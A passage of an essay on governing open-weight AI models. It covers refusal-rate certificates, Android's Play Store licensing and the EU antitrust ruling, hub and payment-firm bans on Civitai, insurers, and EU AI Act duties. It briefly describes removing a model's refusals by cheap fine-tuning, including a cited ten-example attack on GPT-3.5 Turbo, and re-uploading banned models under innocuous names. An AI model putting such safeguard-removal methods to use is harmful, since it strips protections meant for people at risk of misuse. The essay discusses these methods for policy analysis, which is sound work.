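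Encryption software also faces determined attackers, and the history of FIPS 140 shows how much testing can miss. Laboratories check an algorithm partly by comparing its results with known correct answers. A module can give the correct answer every time and still leak information through how long it takes, as OpenSSL's did. NIST's entry for *Certificate #4985* (2025), which covers OpenSSL's module, warns that it gives no assurance about the minimum strength of the keys the module generates.

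A little statistics shows how much even a perfect score would leave open. Suppose a certifier sends M 1,000 dangerous requests, chosen at random from a much larger collection, and M refuses all of them. Its true failure rate, *f*, on that collection may still be above zero. The chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 attempts is

(1 − *f*)^1000

This is about 5% when *f* is 0.3%. The certifier can therefore be fairly confident that M fails on no more than about three requests in a thousand. That may be excellent for the hospital. But if the rate were 0.3%, a fraudster who tried 1,000 independent requests of the same kind would have about a 95% chance of getting at least one answer.

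The calculation also holds only if the fraudster's requests resemble the certifier's. They may not, since the fraudster is looking for the kinds of request that M handles worst. The certifier could also hire people to attack the model, but if they failed to break it in a week, others might still break it in a year.

### What a certificate for M could honestly claim

A certificate that called M "safe" would claim more than anyone could test. A more modest one might read:

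> On 3 February, an independent tester sent 1,000 requests, chosen at random from a collection of 20,000 about fraud and weapons, to the model whose files have the hashes listed below. The model ran on the listed software and settings, without a separate filter, and refused 968 of the requests. This result does not cover other kinds of request, other software, or any changed copy of the model. It expires in one year.

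The true failure rate for requests like these is probably between 2.3% and 4.5%. The certificate should give this range too, so that buyers don't overinterpret a tiny difference between two models. Buyers would need to know how the tester judged a refusal, because a model may begin by declining and then provide most of the answer. They should also be able to see who paid for the test.

The hospital could use the certificate to compare M with other models given the same test. It would have to decide for itself whether 968 refusals were enough. If it planned to run M with the laboratory's filter, it would want a second result for the two together, since the filter might catch many of the 32 requests that M didn't refuse.

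The certificate wouldn't cover M2, because its files would have different hashes. The stranger could apply for a separate certificate, which would accurately record a poor result, perhaps 200 refusals out of 1,000. A certificate can be accurate without a pass mark, though buyers in a hurry would probably prefer one.

The certificate also wouldn't cover the copy the hospital had fine-tuned on its patients' notes, even if that copy refused as reliably as before. Under FIPS 140, a maker can often avoid full validation after a small change, because engineers can identify which security features the change affects. A certifier couldn't safely apply the 30% rule to weights, because even a little fine-tuning can remove most of a model's refusals. It would have to repeat the whole refusal test on every new set of weights.

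Someone could test popular compressed copies of M once and add their hashes to the certificate. A volunteer's version would then be as easy to check as the original. The hospital's copy exists only inside the hospital, so the hospital would have to pay for its own test or use the model without a certificate.

The certifier could also help people who plan to change M by fine-tuning a copy on a few hundred harmless examples, repeating the test, and reporting how many refusals remained. If the number fell from 968 to 600, the hospital would know to test its own version before using it. A fall to only 950 would be encouraging, but the hospital's training data might still have a different effect.

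## What changes when access depends on the name?

The hospital may prefer a certified copy of M, but it is free to run M2. It would have a stronger reason to avoid M2 if it needed something available only with approved models, such as an app store, a payment service or an insurance policy. Copying the weights doesn't provide any of these. Whoever controls access to them can enforce a norm that the licence leaves out, though the norm then no longer depends on a name alone.

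### Android and the Play Store

Google publishes the code of its phone software, Android, and anyone may change it and sell devices that run the result. Google's own apps are not open source. They include the Play Store, where most people with Android phones get their other apps. The Android Open Source Project's *Android Compatibility program overview* describes how a manufacturer can qualify for them:

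1. It builds a device that runs Android.
2. It makes sure the device meets a list of technical requirements, which Google writes.
3. It runs a free set of tests to confirm that the device can run ordinary Android apps.
4. It may then ask Google for a licence to the apps and prepare to use the Android trademark.

A company that passes the Kubernetes tests and accepts the terms gets to use the name, but Google can still refuse to license the Play Store to a manufacturer whose phone passes Android's tests. In the Android Open Source Project's *Compatibility Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, Google says it typically checks a device itself before licensing the store. It also won't license the store for obsolete versions of Android. Manufacturers may still sell phones that run those versions, but without the store or the Android name.

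Few manufacturers could do without the Play Store. The European Commission's *Antitrust* (2018), which announced a decision under EU competition law, put the store's share of app downloads on Android devices at more than 90%. Users couldn't lawfully download the store themselves, so they expected to find it on a new phone.

Google also used the store to stop manufacturers from selling other companies' forks. Any manufacturer that wanted Google's apps had to promise not to sell even one device running a version of Android that Google hadn't approved. Six of the largest manufacturers refused to build devices for Amazon's fork, Fire OS, telling Amazon that this would clearly breach their agreements with Google. The Commission fined Google €4.34 billion for these agreements and other practices, such as making manufacturers install its search app and browser.

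In 2022 the EU's General Court annulled the part of the decision about payments to manufacturers that installed only Google's search app, and reduced the fine to €4.125 billion. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), upheld the reduced fine in July 2026 (*Google Android*, 2026).

The Commission accepted that Google could require compatibility on devices that carried its apps, but objected to Google controlling what other devices those manufacturers sold. Google replied that it had to protect its reputation. The General Court thought Google could have done so by reserving the names "Google" and "Android" for approved devices, which would have restricted competition less, and Google had offered no detailed evidence that this would fail. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Second Chamber)* (2026) rejected Google's challenge on this point as inadmissible because appeals are limited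 to questions of law. The General Court's view therefore stands, but the CJEU has not ruled on whether reserving the names would have been enough.

The laboratory could try the part of Google's approach that the Commission accepted. Suppose it runs a paid medical search tool that M can consult, and lets only derivatives that pass a refusal test connect to it. This would give access to the student with a careful derivative but not to the stranger. If the laboratory dominated its market, it could break the law against abuse of dominance by also cutting off any software supplier that sold a product built on M2. A small laboratory has less to fear from this law, but suppliers could also manage without its tool. Batchelor, Terra and Leshev expect the July judgment to make abuse of dominance easier to prove, in *Google Android, the Final Chapter* (2026).

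Fire OS doesn't show how well withholding the Play Store would have worked by itself, because Amazon lacked the manufacturers too. The General Court also accepted that Fire OS might have failed for other reasons. Google dropped the ban for Europe in 2018, announcing in *Complying with the EC's Android decision* that manufacturers that shipped its apps could also build forked phones and tablets for the European Economic Area.

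### What hubs forbid

A hub can refuse to give M2 a page. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that hosting sites can set terms of service under which they remove models modified for harmful purposes.

Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, compared the rules of seven hubs that host image models. All seven prohibit or restrict models for imitating real people, spreading hate or infringing intellectual property, but only four have rules about scenes of cruel violence. The researchers sorted the forbidden purposes into ten categories, none of which covers a model's lack of safeguards. They were listing harmful services, so they might have left out a rule against such models. A hub that wanted to remove openly uncensored models could still find them with the kind of search 10a Labs used.

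Wang and colleagues combined the seven hubs' rules into one list, then searched these hubs and an eighth, CivArchive, which publishes no content policy. They used a language model to sort the results and identified 23,947 listings that advertised a purpose forbidden by the list, counting versions and copies separately. About three-quarters were for sexual or nude images. Many of these models were probably allowed where they appeared, since a hub may not have every rule on the list. In a sample of 500, the language model's classifications matched those of human reviewers 90% of the time.

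Four developers added 107 politically sensitive Chinese phrases to the descriptions of 12 models and called this an anti-theft measure. If someone copies a description to a hub that censors such phrases, the hub may take the copy down. The laboratory could try the same against unwanted copies of M, but anyone who noticed the phrases could delete them.

### Payment firms and Civitai

Civitai is the hub where most of these image models first appeared. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found that people uploaded almost 2,400 new models there for imitating real people in December 2024. One user had uploaded 975 in total. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) surveyed 221,304 Civitai files and found that 33,804 (15%) were flagged as imitating a real person.

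Civitai (2025) later wrote that in January its card payment processors had told it to remove all adult content or lose the ability to take payments. In April Civitai banned content depicting incest, self-harm and certain fetishes, and made models of real people harder to find (404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*). This didn't satisfy the card processor, and Civitai announced that it would have to pause card payments from 23 May (404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*).

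That same week, Civitai banned all models and images of real people. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) says the ban was required to continue talks with specialist payment companies, and also cites new laws, including the US Take It Down Act. The ban had no exception for harmless pictures, and even covered fan art of Indiana Jones because a real person, Harrison Ford, played the character.

Civitai then deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, according to research described in 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. No developer seems to have sued over sexual pictures of real people, but payment firms got these models removed within months. Civitai's users probably didn't ask for the removal, since many of them came for that content. According to 404 Media, the payment firms acted because they didn't want to be associated with it. If so, the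 reputation that mattered was that of companies that had no part in making the models but could cut off Civitai's income.

The number of people buying credit on Civitai fell from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September. In October the site opened a separate version that accepts cards and has no adult content, and kept adult content on the main site. It also announced plans to let other people run their own versions of Civitai, so that no payment firm or government could shut them all down.

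### Where the deleted models went

Volunteers had started saving copies of Civitai's models before the site deleted any. They organised on Discord, shared software for uploading models in batches, and moved many of the files to Hugging Face. In July 2025, 404 Media found over 5,000 of the deleted models there. Most had names such as "LORA" or "Test model", so a person searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not have found them. The volunteers also built a site where people could enter a deleted model's name, old address or hash and get a link to the new copy. A certifier could use hashes in the same way to help buyers find tested models.

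These 5,000 or so models are about a tenth of those Civitai deleted. More may have survived elsewhere, and the ban could not affect files people had already saved on their own computers.

Wang and colleagues describe a sudden migration to CivArchive on 24 April, the day after Civitai tightened its rules. Nearly half of the April listings in their study appeared on CivArchive that day. But CivArchive seems to have served mainly as a backup, since most of these models apparently stayed on their original hubs. Of the 8,318 listings the researchers found on CivArchive, 997 (12%) were for models that their original hub, Civitai in every case, had removed.

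They also found that new listings on Civitai itself barely fell, from 451 in April to 446 in May. This is only weak evidence that the bans failed, because the figures include sexual content that Civitai still allowed and probably leave out models it deleted before the researchers looked.

CivArchive stores many of its files on Hugging Face. The researchers traced 3,820 of them to 424 accounts, and about 80% of the repositories involved had a missing or empty description. A few accounts also do most of the repackaging of uncensored language models. Hugging Face could therefore remove many copies by acting against a small number of uploaders. Wang and colleagues want hubs to share the hashes of models they ban, which would help catch exact copies, but an uploader could get around the check by changing the file slightly.

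Uploaders who move to another commercial hub may not escape the payment processors. Many Civitai users went to a rival, Tensor.Art, which announced similar restrictions in July 2025, also under pressure from payment processors. A free archive run by volunteers has less income to lose.

### Buyers and insurers

Large buyers can also give suppliers a reason to offer an approved version, as US federal agencies do by requiring validated encryption modules. A hospital group could buy only from suppliers whose models appear on a certifier's list, and a supplier who wanted the contract would then have no reason to use M2.

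In a checklist for companies planning to use open-weight models, Cooley advises them to investigate where the weights came from, particularly if somebody has modified them or supplied them through an intermediary. A buyer who followed this advice might well discover what the stranger had done. But that step mainly concerns the buyer's legal rights and duties, and the checklist doesn't include a safety label.

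Cooley also warns that companies running a model themselves may have no indemnity (a promise from the developer to cover certain losses) if its output is harmful or inaccurate. The laboratory could sell this indemnity to customers who use an unchanged copy of M. It would not have to cover losses caused by M2, even though the stranger is free to copy the weights.

An insurer could apply the same principle by covering only losses from models on an approved list. The insurers who backed Underwriters Laboratories had a similar interest. Under such a policy, the hospital would have to ask whether its fine-tuned copy of M was still covered. If the policy required a new test after every change, some hospitals would probably stop fine-tuning, even when it would make the model more useful.

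### How EU law treats a changed model

A law can make some safety duties compulsory whatever the licence allows. The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. A provider is whoever develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. As a rough guide, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the rules cover models that took more than 10^23 floating point operations (basic calculations) to train and can generate language, images or video.

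| Duty | Most general-purpose models | Open source models without systemic risk | Models with systemic risk, open source or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
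| Test for and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |

To qualify for the open source exemption, the laboratory must release M free of charge under a free and open source licence, and publish its weights and details of its structure and use. The laboratory loses the exemption if M poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also classify a model below that threshold as a systemic risk if it is as capable as the most advanced models. If M isn't classified as a systemic risk, these rules don't require the laboratory to make it refuse any requests.

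People who modify a model rarely become providers themselves. Under the Commission's guidelines, the threshold for becoming one is a third of the computing used to train the original. Suppose M has 10 billion weights and the laboratory trained it on 10 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight per token, so training M took about 6 × 10^23 operations and the threshold is about 2 × 10^23. If the stranger removed the refusals by training M on another 10 million tokens, that would take about 6 × 10^17 operations, less than 1/300,000 of the threshold.

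The threshold may not be decisive. The law firm CMS, in *General-purpose AI models*, calls it only indicative and says the main test is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. If M were one of the most powerful models, a regulator could argue that removing its refusals increased the systemic risk, even if this took little computing. The Commission's FAQ makes that argument harder, since it says modifiers become providers only in exceptional cases and gives the one-third threshold as the test. The guidelines aren't binding, and the CJEU would make the final decision.

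Even a modifier who becomes a provider has lighter documentation duties, covering only the changes and any new training data. If these duties applied to the stranger, the stranger would have to keep an honest record of how M2 differed from M. That record would be more informative than the notice of changes Apache requires.

Other laws may apply to companies that use M2. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points to the EU's product liability directive as a way to hold companies responsible for the modified models they deploy.

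### What the Code of Practice is worth as a label

A provider can show that it complies with the AI Act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Otherwise, it has to demonstrate compliance another way and persuade the Commission that its methods are adequate. Signing therefore has a practical benefit for the provider, and buyers might also take it as a sign of good conduct.

In the first year of these duties, a company's signature was weak evidence that it was keeping all its promises, because the Commission's AI Office had said it would treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they hadn't yet carried out every commitment. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules with fines, although models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

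Fines make a company's signature on the code of practice more credible, but most of that credibility comes from the AI Act, which also applies to companies that don't sign. Meta, for example, refused to sign in July 2025 (PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*). It still has the same legal duties, and a buyer can't infer from the missing signature that Meta is breaking the law.

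The signature would also be easy to misread. If M has no systemic risk, the laboratory's duties under the Act mostly concern copyright and documentation, but a buyer might assume the signature meant somebody had checked M's refusals. Anyone who built on M2 would also be wrong to assume the signature covered it.

### Who controls the gatekeepers?

These forms of control give companies a lot of power, which they may use badly. Payment firms demanded that Civitai remove all adult content, including legal content. The later ban on models of real people also removed some that might have had a legitimate use. Two depicted Vladimir Putin, and 404 Media pointed out that people might have wanted them for satire. An uploader who lost a harmless model could complain to Civitai, but Civitai was following conditions set by others.

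Gatekeepers can also extend their conditions over time. Google announced in June 2026 that it would require app developers to verify their identity with the company, starting on 30 September in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand (Android Developers Blog, 2026). The requirement would reach all certified Android devices worldwide in 2027. The first phase includes apps from stores run by Samsung, Xiaomi and other companies. F-Droid, an independent app store, estimates that over 95% of Android devices outside China are certified (cited in The Hacker News, *Google Sets Sept. 30 Deadline for Android Developer Verification in Four Countries*, 2026).

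Google presents this as a safety measure, and it does make it harder for people caught distributing harmful apps to return under a new name, which is the problem Friedman and Resnick identified with easily replaced pseudonyms. But a student with good reasons to stay anonymous could lose almost all of their app's audience. If one company controlled access to most users of open models in the same way, it could also reject derivatives that competed with its own.

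*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that limiting access to weights may not solve the problem. It cites an experiment in which researchers compromised the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, using only ten examples and spending less than $0.20. This is a good reason not to assume closed models are safe, but OpenAI could respond by screening the examples customers submit or closing their accounts. The laboratory has no such options once the stranger has downloaded M.

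Supporters of gatekeeping can accept that determined people will find a copy, because making misuse harder for everyone else can still prevent a lot of harm. Suppose 100 people want to misuse a model, and each has a 50% chance of finding a suitable one and getting it to work. On average, 50 will succeed. If hubs and payment firms reduce the chance to 5%, only five will. That would be a great improvement where each success harms one more person, as with sexual pictures of people who haven't consented. It would be little comfort if a single success could cause a disaster, because the chance of at least one success among the 100 would still be

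1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%

Civitai's ban probably made misuse harder for casual users, who could no longer find a model by typing a celebrity's name into the site. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* predicted that the ban would significantly hamper people trying to make pictures of real people, "at least temporarily". None of these studies counted the pictures made before and after the ban, so the size of the effect is unknown.

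Many of the other models remain very easy to use. Wang and colleagues matched 3,928 of the listings in their study to models that run on Runware, a commercial service whose customers don't have to download or install anything. Runware would be much easier to pressure than an anonymous uploader.
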